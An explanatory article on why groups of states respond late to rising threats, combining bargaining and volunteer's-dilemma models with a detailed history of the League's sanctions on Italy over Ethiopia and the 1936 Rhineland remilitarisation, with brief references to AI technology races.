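# Delayed collective response and deterrence in technology races: historical cases and how they are used

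## Why groups of states respond late to a rising threat

A delayed collective response is a group's failure to act together against a visible threat while acting was still easier or more likely to work. Typically, one state rearms, seizes territory or pursues a new weapon, and its neighbours see this happening, often in some detail, but respond late, weakly or one at a time. The standard example is Europe in the 1930s, when Britain and France let Germany rearm and expand before going to war with it in 1939. The same pattern comes up in arguments about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and, most recently, advanced AI.

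Calling a response late means judging that an earlier one would have gone better, and no one can observe how the earlier one would have gone. Some states waited and came to no great harm, and some struck early and made things worse. It therefore helps to work out first when waiting is a mistake for a single state, and then why several states together may wait even though each would have acted alone.

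### Deterrence, promises and races

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing the other side that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Deterrence by denial makes the action unlikely to succeed, for instance by placing enough troops on a border that an invader cannot win quickly. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to retaliate, perhaps somewhere else and by other means. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how to protect distant allies, notes that governments mostly combine the two, and emphasizes what the potential attacker believes. An army does not deter an attacker who overlooks it or expects it not to fight. The study also warns that even a believable threat can fail against a state that sees no tolerable alternative to war. Deterrence fails about as often because the attacker is desperate as because it sees an opportunity.

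Credibility is the other side's belief that the deterrer will carry out its threat. Words alone rarely create it, and the political scientist James Fearon used a small bargaining model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to show why. If making a statement carries no penalty, a state that is bluffing has the same reason to make it as a state that would fight, so the listener learns nothing and behaves as before. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. States persuade better by taking steps that a bluffing state would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops, stationing them abroad, signing a treaty or staking a leader's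 standing at home, but the most persuasive steps often carry a real risk of war.

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members promise to act against any member that attacks another. An alliance is narrower. Its members usually have a particular enemy in mind and agree beforehand what each owes the others if that enemy attacks. Henry Kissinger argued in *Diplomacy* that an alliance creates an obligation more predictable than each member's judgment of its own interest when a crisis comes, whereas collective security leaves members to interpret each incident for themselves, and so works only if they see the threat in nearly identical terms. That condition is hard to meet, so a potential attacker may well find a promise to resist anyone, anywhere, less credible than a promise to defend one neighbour against another, even though the broader promise sounds stronger.

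Preventive action uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while pre-emption means striking first because an attack seems imminent. Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. If striking first improves a state's chance of winning by enough relative to both sides' combined losses from war, then under any peaceful division of what they dispute, at least one side would gain from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even in 1914, when Europe's leaders held extreme views about the value of moving first, they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

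An arms race is a contest in military strength. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, explains that because this strength is relative, each side has to keep pace just to maintain its position. A technology race is a contest among states, firms or laboratories to gain a capability first, whether or not it is a weapon. Two rivals can run an arms race for decades at rough parity, but in a technology race they believe there is a finishing line, and being second may be worth very little. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of people in such a race, with a choice between safe and unsafe development, and found that being behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. The atomic bomb was the object of both kinds of race.

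Outsiders can count a rival's planes and missiles, but AI capabilities are harder to count, and the tests that measure them are often inaccurate, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Governments looking at the same rival may therefore reach quite different views of how far ahead it is, which can make a joint response harder to organise.

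### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a state has something at stake worth V: a border, an ally, its own independence. It can confront a rising rival now, with chance p₁ of winning and at cost c₁. Or it can wait. If it waits, a war comes later with probability q, which it would win with chance p₂ at cost c₂; otherwise there is no war and it keeps what it has. Counting defeat as the loss of the whole stake:

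- acting now is worth p₁V − c₁
- waiting is worth (1 − q)V + q(p₂V − c₂)

Suppose the stakes are worth V = 100 to a state, which has an 80% chance of winning a war now at a cost of 20. Acting now is then worth 60. If the state waits, it keeps the full 100 unless war comes later, which has probability q. If the rival is arming faster, so that the state would have only a 50% chance of winning a later war (p₂ = 0.5) at a cost of 40, waiting is worth 100 − 90q, which is less than 60 once q exceeds 0.44. If the state is instead rearming and would have a 90% chance of winning later at a cost of 20, waiting is worth 100 − 30q. This is 70 even if war is certain, so waiting is always better.

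| Chance of a later war | Act now | Wait while the rival gains | Wait while rearming successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 82 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 28 | 76 |

Rearranging the inequality makes it easier to read. Acting now is better when

q > [(1 − p₁)V + c₁] / [(1 − p₂)V + c₂]

The numerator is the loss the state expects from fighting now, and the denominator is the loss it expects from fighting later. In the example with the stronger rival, the ratio is 40/90. With successful rearmament it is 40/30, which is above 1, so no probability of a later war can exceed it. Showing that war was coming anyway therefore does not by itself show that a state should have fought sooner. The later war must also be worse, which depends on how fast both sides were arming.

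Two allies can therefore disagree about whether to act without either being foolish or timid. Suppose both face the same enemy, have the same intelligence, and put the chance of war at 0.6. For an ally whose relative strength has peaked, acting is worth 60 and waiting 46, so it prefers to act. For an ally halfway through building an air force, as Britain was in 1938, waiting may be worth 82, so it may prefer to wait.

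Allies can also disagree about when to act because their stakes differ. Suppose a more distant ally has the same odds and costs as the state facing the stronger rival, but a stake of only 40. Fighting a later war would be worth 0.5 × 40 − 40 = −20 to this ally, so it would give way instead and get zero. Acting now is worth 12 to it and waiting is worth 40(1 − q), where q is the chance of a later challenge, so it wants early action only when q exceeds 0.7. If q is 0.6, the ally with more to lose wants to act now, but the distant one prefers to wait.

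The model is crude in some ways that matter. It treats early action as a war, though a firm threat might make the rival back down with little loss, which would make acting early look better. It also assumes that an early victory ends the threat. A beaten rival may rebuild, in secret and with a grievance, and then the state has incurred c₁ and still faces a later war. The value of q may also change while everyone waits, since arming may frighten the rival off or convince it to attack before its opportunity passes. Finally, the term (1 − q)V assumes that the waiting state keeps everything if war never comes, but a much stronger rival can take a great deal without fighting.

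### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys things that the winner could have had intact, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. The second, called the commitment problem, is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

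In a numerical example of Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.3, but from the next period on with probability 0.7. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by 2. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize today, worth 1. From tomorrow, the stronger rival will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which is 0.9 of the prize. The remaining 0.1 per period is worth 0.9 today. Peace therefore yields at most 1.9, less than the 5 expected from war, so the declining state attacks.

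Yet a permanent division of 60 to 40 in the declining state's favour would have given it 6 and the rising state 4, against the 3 or less that the rising state can expect from a war. Both would prefer this deal to war, but the rising state will have the power to reopen it once the balance shifts, and there is no court to stop it. In general, the declining state gains by attacking when δr₂ − r₁ > k(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on the next period, r₁ and r₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the power shift, and k is the damage the declining state would suffer from war. This condition is easier to meet when the expected decline is larger or the damage from war is smaller.

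In Fearon's account, the two sides agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives. The declining state fears a future attack less than the peace it would later have to accept. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly for this reason. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans at Austria-Hungary's expense, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon argues more cautiously that the preventive motive made the Germans readier to risk war but did not produce the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

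Concessions raise a similar difficulty. If the disputed territory is a source of strength, handing it over puts the other side in a stronger position to make its next demand. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust Stalin to stop there, and this led to a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argued that the commitment problems behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks share one basic mechanism.

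Although this argument alone favors acting early and might make delay seem more puzzling, Fearon's model also gives the declining state an alternative to attacking. If it could commit itself to fighting later rather than accepting harsher demands, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to attack now. A firm alliance can partly provide that commitment. A rising state can also limit its own new strength to avoid provoking an attack. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" as an example, since a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the problem for a United States that might gain a decisive advantage through AI. It concludes that reassuring adversaries would be hard if they were already sure of American domination, and considerably easier if they were only worried about it.

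### Leaving it to someone else

Buck-passing means leaving another state to confront a threat. In the earlier example, an ally with a 0.6 chance of a later war values acting at 60 and waiting at 46. If another state acted instead, with the same 80% chance of success and without any loss to the ally, that would be worth 80 to the ally. When the chance of this is above 41%, the ally does better to wait, even though it would have acted if it were alone. The other state can make the same calculation, so both may wait.

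In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) try to explain why the European powers made opposite mistakes before the two world wars. Before 1914 the powers tied themselves to their allies almost unconditionally. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging, because when one member goes over the edge, it drags the rest along. In 1912, for example, the French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. Before 1939 the powers held back and hoped that others would do the fighting.

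Christensen and Snyder trace the difference to beliefs about attack and defence. If governments expect quick conquest, they cannot risk letting an ally fall, so they rush to help. If they expect defenders to hold, standing aside looks safe, since the ally can probably manage alone and the aggressor will be exhausted even if it wins. Before each world war, governments drew their expectations from the last big war and got them almost exactly backwards. Defence was strong in 1914, and attackers had much better prospects by the late 1930s.

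The explanation is perhaps a little too neat. It has one main variable and two cases, and Christensen and Snyder chose the variable to tell those cases apart. They address some rival explanations, arguing for instance that ideology cannot be the whole reason France and the Soviet Union failed to combine, because republican France had formed a tight alliance with the tsar. They also admit that they did not look hard for evidence that leaders in the 1930s avoided firm alliances because they blamed such alliances for the war in 1914. The explanation also has an implication beyond Europe. Where only two great powers matter, as in the Cold War, neither can pass the buck to a third party, so delay must have other causes.

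*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced a simple game of the same name that models the free-riding part of the problem. Each of n players decides separately whether to act, and one volunteer is enough. If anybody acts, everyone gains a benefit b, and each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. Each player would prefer that someone else act, but would rather volunteer than have nobody act.

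With no way to settle whose job it is, the natural solution when all players are alike is for each to act with some probability. That probability has to leave every player indifferent. Acting yields b − c for certain, while standing aside yields b unless all the others stand aside too. The two are equal when the chance that all n − 1 others stand aside is c/b, so each player stands aside with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is

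(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

When the cost of acting is half the benefit, the chance of failure is 25% for two players and 42% for five, and it approaches 50% as the group grows. The cost to whoever acts matters more than the number of players. When that cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance of failure is 1% for two players and 6% for five. When it is nine tenths, the chances are 81% and 88%.

Real people act somewhat more often than the theory predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave students in Mannheim this choice for small sums of money. When acting cost half the benefit, 39% did not act in pairs (the theory predicts 50%) and 72% did not act in groups of five (the theory predicts 84%). If their choices were independent, nobody would have acted in about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five. The larger group made each person less willing to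 act, but it raised the chance that nobody acted by much less than the equation implies.

Diekmann's experiments with unequal pairs are more relevant to international politics, where one state usually finds it easier to act than the rest. When acting cost one player 10 and the other 50, only 5% of the low-cost players declined to act, against 81% of the high-cost players. The players seem to have understood who was expected to act. In groups of five with a smaller difference (a cost of 40 for one player and 50 for the others), the pattern reversed, with 70% of the lower-cost players declining to act, against 44% of the others. The players were students answering a questionnaire, which is very different from governments facing a crisis, but the results suggest that a clear leader helps if everyone can see who it is, and that a slight advantage in a larger group may not be enough.

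Unlike Diekmann's students, governments can watch each other and change their minds. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie 1994) shows that each player then has to decide how long to wait before volunteering, in the hope that someone else goes first. This version fits the historical pattern better than the original game does, since most of the states eventually acted. The order in which states decide can also matter. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad 2024) models states facing raiders and finds that raids are fewest when the least attractive targets decide first and the most attractive last.

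The volunteer's dilemma assumes that one volunteer is enough, which is its weakest assumption when applied to states. Stopping a great power may take several states, and each one's burden may shrink as others join. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) lets the cost fall steeply with each extra volunteer. In that version, with a cost of half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts drops to 11% for two players and 20% for five. If the cost is low enough, larger groups become more likely to act. Whether a big coalition is a handicap therefore depends a good deal on whether its members can share the work.

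### Reasons for delay, and how to tell them apart

Free-riding is only one possible explanation for a late response. If a government was free-riding, the records of its cabinet meetings should be full of guesses about what its ally would do, and it should have been willing to act once it was sure that nobody else would. A government that still refused to act when it was plainly alone had some other reason.

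Uncertainty about a rival's intentions is the most defensible reason for delay. A state that rearms may want conquest, equality, or only safety, and a harsh response to a frightened state can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. This uncertainty, represented by doubt about q in the inequality, should produce hesitation that fades as evidence comes in. The test is therefore whether leaders changed course when the rival did something a merely defensive state would not do.

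Voters, budgets and coalition partners can delay a response that the government itself thinks necessary. Models that treat each state as a single decision-maker leave out these domestic pressures, but they appear in the archives. In July 1914, by Fearon's account, the German chancellor avoided asking London directly what it would do, partly because Germany would have lost the support of its own Social Democrats if it had looked like the aggressor.

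When verification (checking whether parties keep an agreement) is poor, a violation can go on for years while governments argue about whether it is happening. Even an honest state may be unable to prove its strength, because revealing the evidence can weaken it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia was almost certain that it would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could have corrected Russia's estimate only by revealing how it planned to win.

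The last possible explanation is that a government waited on purpose, to gain time. This is the easiest excuse to invent afterwards, so the test has to be fairly strict. The government should have said so in private at the time, armed during the delay, and become stronger relative to its rival, since a year of rearming gives a state no advantage if its enemy rearms faster.

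## Ethiopia and the Rhineland, 1935–36

In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia. Five months later Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, German territory that the peace treaties required it to keep demilitarized. Britain and France, the leading members of the League of Nations, had expected both moves. Their sanctions on Italy were too weak to save Ethiopia, but still lost them Italy's help against Germany. After German troops entered the Rhineland, neither government wanted to press Italy any further.

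### What the treaties required

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, committed every member to defend the territory of the others. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant committed an act of war against all the rest, who promised to cut off trade and finance with it at once. But the League's Council could only recommend military action. In 1921 the members agreed that each would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred, and that they could apply sanctions in stages.

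Article 16 was meant as a deterrent. Nicholas Mulder's 2019 doctoral thesis, *The Economic Weapon*, describes how the article's supporters remembered the blockades of the First World War and expected the mere threat of sudden economic ruin to keep governments peaceful. The threat worked twice, both times against small states. Mulder's 2022 magazine essay of the same name recounts how the League threatened Yugoslavia in 1921 over an incursion into Albania, and Greece in 1925 over a border war with Bulgaria, and how both gave way.

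The Locarno treaty of 1925 covered only western Europe. France, Germany and Belgium promised not to attack one another, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the promise. Germany also voluntarily accepted a rule that the Treaty of Versailles had already imposed on it, to keep troops and fortifications out of the land west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide on the east bank. If Germany broke this rule, the normal procedure was to complain to the League Council. The guarantors had to help at once only if the violation was "flagrant", and only after each had satisfied itself that the violation was unprovoked aggression and that the massing of troops in the zone called for immediate action.

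The guarantee protected Germany as well as France. If France had attacked Germany, Britain and Italy would have been obliged to help Germany, so a French government that sent troops into the Rhineland on its own judgment that a German violation was "flagrant" risked being treated as the aggressor. British governments also refused to discuss military plans with any of the parties, so nobody had worked out what a joint response would involve.

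### Sanctions on Italy

Mussolini and his colonial minister, Emilio De Bono, began planning the conquest of Ethiopia in the autumn of 1932. By February 1934 the Italian leadership had set the invasion for early autumn 1935, when the rains ended, according to *Collective Security against Aggression, 1931–1935*, a chapter of Mulder's 2022 book on the history of sanctions. Mussolini wanted land for Italian settlers. He also had a preventive motive, because he thought Italy had to win before the emperor, Haile Selassie, could build a modern army (Bruce Strang, *Collective failure*, 2024).

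For a while, Germany delayed Mussolini's plans for Ethiopia. In July 1934 Austrian Nazis murdered Austria's chancellor in an attempted coup. Mussolini moved several divisions to the frontier, and Hitler backed down. Italy had shown it could stop Germany by threatening force, and the French government valued this far above Ethiopia. In January 1935 the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, indicated to Mussolini that France would not obstruct him in Africa. In April, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Stresa to oppose further German treaty violations, and French and Italian officers began to discuss a military alliance.

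Meanwhile, Italy assembled nearly 390,000 soldiers and 100,000 support personnel in its colonies beside Ethiopia, and supplied them through the Suez Canal. Mulder calls it the largest army that a European power had ever sent to Africa, and the British and French governments could not have missed it.

Britain took the lead at Geneva largely because of its voters. Strang argues that by-elections had convinced Stanley Baldwin's government that it would lose the coming general election if it abandoned the League, but that its ministers and commanders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy. The sanctions reflected both concerns. In September 1935, before the invasion, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and Laval, by then French prime minister, ruled out a naval blockade or closing the Suez Canal, and their governments settled on moderate sanctions.

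The League acted quickly for a first attempt at sanctions. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and within four days the League Council had found it in breach of the Covenant. Fifty-two countries took part in the sanctions, which came into force on 18 November, less than seven weeks into the war.

According to Cristiano Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, League members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending to it, and buying its goods other than gold and silver. They also stopped selling it certain war materials, but only those that came mainly from League members, since Italy could easily have bought the others elsewhere.

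The refusal to buy Italian goods was the core of the package. A CIA-published review of Mulder's book describes a choice between an "Admiralty way" and a "Treasury way". The Admiralty way was to blockade the target's imports, which many people thought inhumane in peacetime, especially if the blockade included food. The Treasury way was to stop the target from earning foreign currency until it could no longer pay for imports. According to Strang, this would have taken roughly a year with Italy, which seemed soon enough because most observers expected the war to last longer.

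Mussolini had prepared for sanctions by stockpiling raw materials and controlling the movement of money. A month after they began, his government held a "Day of Faith" on which women gave their jewellery to the state to be melted down for its gold reserve. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* adds that Mussolini used the sanctions to rally support for the war and to blame foreigners for hardship at home. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began.

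### Why the League left out oil

An oil embargo might have worked faster. The British cabinet approved one in principle on 9 October 1935, and League members discussed it on 2 November, along with embargoes on coal, pig iron and steel. They put off the decision and in January 1936 dropped the proposal on the grounds that it would probably be ineffective.

The obvious obstacle to an oil embargo was the United States, which did not belong to the League and produced two thirds of the world's oil. In May 1933 President Roosevelt's envoy Norman Davis had promised that the United States would not undermine joint action against a state it agreed was the aggressor. That month, Senator Hiram Johnson amended an arms-embargo bill to cover both sides in any war, and his amendment became the basis of the Neutrality Act of August 1935. Banning arms sales to both sides favoured Italy, which, unlike Ethiopia,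 had its own arms factories. The act also gave Roosevelt no power to stop oil shipments, and American companies increased theirs to Italy fivefold.

In February 1936 a committee of experts advised the League on what an oil embargo could achieve. The committee estimated that even if every country joined, the embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. An embargo by League members alone would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy, unless the United States limited its exports to their normal level before 1935.

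Strang gives two reasons besides the American position for leaving oil out of the sanctions: the fear that Italy would attack League members in response, and France's wish to keep Italy as a partner against Germany. Ristuccia believes Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join them if they had really wanted to, though he offers this only as a personal opinion. Baldwin had said in November 1934 that he would never approve a naval blockade of any country until he knew what the United States would do. This may have been prudence or a way to make sure the question never came up. When Anthony Eden, who had replaced Hoare, proposed an oil embargo again on 2 March 1936, opponents in both the British and French cabinets blocked it.

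### The Hoare–Laval plan, poison gas and the end of sanctions

League members were due to discuss oil sanctions again on 12 December 1935. Four days earlier, Hoare and Laval agreed in Paris on a settlement to offer Mussolini. Italy would get large parts of Ethiopia outright and economic control of much of the rest, and the emperor would keep a smaller state with a corridor to the sea. Baldwin's government had won a general election less than four weeks before on a promise to support the League. When French newspapers printed the terms, the outcry forced Hoare to resign within days, and Laval's government fell in January.

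The case for the plan is that Ethiopia would have kept something, whereas by May it had lost everything, and Italy might have stayed on the side of Britain and France. But Mussolini's army was getting stronger, and nobody could have made him keep the bargain once he had absorbed his share. As it was, the plan damaged the sanctions without replacing them, since governments that had given up trade with Italy for the League's sake now knew what its two leading members had been negotiating.

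From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Mussolini had authorised the use of gas to break Ethiopian resistance. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of poison gas in war, and Ethiopia had joined it in 1935. But the Protocol has no procedure for investigating violations and no penalty for them. In practice, the main deterrent was the fear that the enemy would reply in kind, and Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft. Italian officials defended their conduct as retaliation for Ethiopian atrocities. League members discussed reports of the gas attacks in the spring of 1936 but imposed no new sanctions.

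Haile Selassie went into exile in May and appealed to the League in person at the end of June. On 4 July, after hundreds of thousands of Ethiopians had died, the League's members decided to end the sanctions, which they lifted on 15 July. Ristuccia writes that they did so because Italy had already won and because Germany's move into the Rhineland had made the situation in Europe much worse.

### What a full embargo might have done

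The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Mulder's work notes that historians have generally judged the League's sanctions policy weak. Many have thought that including oil would have made it effective. They can cite Mussolini, who, according to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, told Hitler in 1938 that wider sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week".

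The figures do not support Mussolini's claim. The League's experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil in stock by December 1935, and that its forces in the war zone used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army had been given priority, this stock would have lasted at least about two years.

An embargo could still have hurt the economy at home, and Ristuccia tried to estimate how badly, starting with coal. Italy would have needed about 11.0 million tonnes between November 1935 and June 1936. Without deliveries from League members, it would have had 8.6 million: 2.9 million in railway stocks, 1.0 million from its own mines and 4.7 million from Germany. This 22% shortfall would have wrecked the economy if everybody had shared it equally. But industry and transport needed only 6.4 million tonnes, so the government could have met most of their needs by making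 households burn less and halting construction. Italy would have got through as long as Germany kept delivering.

Ristuccia estimated Italian demand for crude oil from monthly data for 1930 to 1935, then considered a scenario in which League members stopped their exports while the United States kept its own at a "peacetime" level. The result depended almost entirely on the definition of "peacetime".

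| American crude per month | Italian reaction | Industrial output, spring 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| 11,415 tonnes (the highest month before the crisis) | None | Down 28% |
| 11,415 tonnes | Doubles the price of oil relative to wages | Almost unchanged |
| About 2,000 tonnes (the average before the crisis) | None | Down 80% |

The equation behind these results is not very reliable from month to month. It puts Italy's demand for crude at 8,400 tonnes in April 1936, 31,656 in May and zero in June. Crude was also a small part of the oil that Italy used. Italy imported about 220,000 tonnes of it in 1935, whereas its transport sector alone burned 2.4 million tonnes of fuel oil and similar products in 1937. The published version of Ristuccia's study, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), includes fuel oil and refinery residues and reaches a different conclusion. It finds that Italy was vulnerable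 and that a League embargo could have succeeded if the United States had merely held its exports of each product to peacetime levels.

Timing is a problem even for this more hopeful version. An oil embargo that began with the other sanctions in November would have become fully effective in late February or early March, and Italy had defeated the main Ethiopian armies by the end of March. The embargo might have made Mussolini settle for less, but it could hardly have stopped the Italian army, which already had its fuel.

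Closing the Suez Canal probably would have stopped Italy's invasion. The Admiralty thought that this alone would force Italy to give in, and Ristuccia treats it as the likely exception to his judgement that nothing short of military action could have changed the result in Ethiopia. Closure was the measure most likely to work, but also the most likely to start a war. Britain would almost certainly have won a naval war with Italy, but it would have lost ships that it wanted to keep for use against Germany and Japan. Hoare and Laval had ruled out closure before the fighting in Ethiopia began.

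Mulder believes the League's worst mistake was failing to help Ethiopia defend itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued at the time that large-scale financial support would "revolutionise the effectiveness of Ethiopian defence". Such support had the great advantage of not depending on American oil companies. But it takes time to turn money into weapons and trained soldiers, so the aid would have had to start by early 1935, when France was still courting Mussolini.

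Mulder also argues in his thesis that fear of sanctions had the unintended effect of encouraging Germany, Italy and Japan to become less dependent on trade, which accelerated their expansion. After Germany walked out of the League in October 1933, its defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ordered the armed forces to prepare for "hostile sanctions", although nobody in Geneva was planning any.

### The decision over the Rhineland

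The demilitarised zone left western Germany open to invasion, so the French army could march in if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia. The historian Gerhard Weinberg called the zone the "single most important guarantee of peace in Europe". That guarantee required a French army that could advance at short notice, but since 1929 France had been spending heavily on the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications on its own side of the border.

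The British and French governments had some warning. In January 1936 the French ambassador in Berlin accused the German foreign ministry of planning to send troops back into the Rhineland. In mid-February Eden suggested to Paris that they negotiate the surrender of the demilitarised zone, which he saw as something to trade for a wider settlement. On 27 February the French cabinet decided that if Germany moved, France would respond only together with the other Locarno powers, Britain, Belgium and Italy.

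Hitler had originally thought of remilitarising the Rhineland in 1937. He told Blomberg on 12 February 1936 that he meant to act sooner, and made up his mind on 1 March, partly because the League was again discussing oil sanctions against Italy and the Locarno powers were quarrelling. Eden proposed oil sanctions the next day. Hitler's pretext was the French parliament's ratification of a pact with the Soviet Union, which he claimed breached Locarno.

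On the morning of Saturday 7 March, about 20,000 German troops entered the zone, in nineteen infantry battalions with a few aircraft. Three of the battalions, perhaps 3,000 men, crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. Hitler told the Reichstag that he had no territorial demands in Europe and offered to rejoin the League and sign a non-aggression pact with France.

Observers at the time struggled to tell how large the force was. The German foreign ministry told the French ambassador that it was 2,000 men and later 9,500, while the American journalist William Shirer heard 50,000. French military intelligence put German strength in the Rhineland at about 295,000 because it counted armed police and Nazi paramilitaries as soldiers. Including the police had some basis, since Blomberg had been secretly training and arming some of them since 1933, but the total was many times the size of the regular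 force.

General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, told ministers that driving the Germans out would require full mobilisation, which would cost 30 million francs a day, and might lead to a general war. He thought the most France could do alone was occupy the Saar, a small coal-mining region on the border, and hold it as a bargaining counter. The ministers belonged to Albert Sarraut's caretaker government, which faced an election in seven weeks. The franc was already under pressure, and investors were moving their money abroad in case of war. Only one minister, Georges Mandel, wanted to send in the army immediately.

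The quarrel over Ethiopia hurt France most at this point. If Italy had been friendly, France could have moved the divisions guarding the Alps to the German frontier. Italy was also a guarantor of Locarno, but Mussolini did not want to enforce the treaty for governments that were imposing sanctions on Italy. Of France's eastern allies, only Czechoslovakia was firmly committed to fighting if France did. Poland's foreign minister assured the French ambassador of his loyalty while telling the German ambassador that Poland would do nothing.

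The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, went to London to ask for support. New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) quotes his call for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures" and interprets it as a proposal for preventive war that failed when Britain refused to back it. This may give him too much credit. France offered its forces to the League only if Britain and Italy did the same, and Flandin brought no concrete plan. He seems to have wanted something more lasting, a British promise to send an army to the continent. If so, Britain's refusal mainly gave France a respectable reason not to advance.

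British ministers did not want a war over the Rhineland. Many people agreed with Lord Lothian that the Germans had only walked into their own backyard. The war secretary, Duff Cooper, told the German ambassador on 8 March that the British would fight for France if Germany invaded it, but probably did not care "two hoots" about Germans reoccupying their own territory. South Africa and Canada made clear that they would not join such a war. The Chiefs of Staff, who had assumed for years that no major war was near, could offer France two divisions with obsolete equipment after three weeks of preparation. They also feared that Japan would take advantage of a war in Europe.

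Eden opposed economic sanctions as well as force. There had been a reasonable case for sanctions two years earlier. In the summer of 1934, according to Mulder's chapter, the German central bank held barely a week's worth of hard currency, and British planners thought a boycott of German goods would make the regime choose between feeding its people and supplying its army. They also worried that Germany would default on the £40–60 million it owed British banks. Article 16 could not be used because it applied to wars, and Germany had not started one. By 1936 Germany had reorganised its trade to save foreign currency, and most of the countries needed for a boycott were already boycotting Italy.

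The outcome in London was a vague statement on 19 March linking British security to that of France, and limited staff talks. The home secretary, John Simon, worried that even these talks would tie Britain so closely to France that the French would stop trying to come to terms with Germany. The talks ended five days after they began.

### Would a French advance have stopped Hitler?

In his memoirs Winston Churchill called the Second World War "The Unnecessary War" and wrote that there "never was a war more easy to stop". Many later writers have picked March 1936 as the moment to stop it. The best-known evidence is again Schmidt's memoir, which recalls that Hitler used to say the forty-eight hours after the march were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that if the French had moved in, the Germans would have had to withdraw "with our tails between our legs". After the war the tank general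 Heinz Guderian told French officers that Hitler would have fallen if France had intervened.

Hitler and Guderian both had reasons to exaggerate. Hitler liked to recall that he had kept his nerve when his generals had lost theirs, and greater danger made the story more impressive. Guderian was talking to his former enemies about their missed chance. Mussolini's boast about sanctions, which Schmidt also recorded, is a similar story and is inconsistent with the oil stocks. Hitler's remark does, however, fit what happened in March 1936. When Blomberg heard that French troops were gathering at the border, he begged Hitler to pull out, and Hitler very nearly did. The foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, talked him out of it. Neurath had a private report from Paris that France would do nothing, and had kept the source to himself.

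According to older accounts, the German troops in the Rhineland had orders to turn back if French troops appeared. The historian Donald Cameron Watt examined the surviving plans in 1966 and found that the Germans were to fight as they withdrew. A French advance would therefore have led to fighting, but Germany had only three battalions west of the Rhine, so France could probably have retaken the west bank once it had mobilised.

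It is much less clear what France would have done next. In 1923 it had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect unpaid reparations. Britain disapproved, German workers went on strike, the franc fell, and the French left two years later having gained little. In 1936 they would have faced a Germany that was rearming quickly, and they would have had no plan for getting out.

There is also little reason to think that a retreat would have brought Hitler down. The historian Ernest May found no evidence that German generals were ready to turn against him in 1936. They wanted the Rhineland back too, and disagreed with him only about the timing. J. T. Emmerson, who wrote a history of the crisis, thought that Hitler never got on better with his generals than in 1935 and 1936. Hitler had also survived a similar humiliation in 1934, when Mussolini forced him to retreat over Austria,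 and he annexed the country less than four years later.

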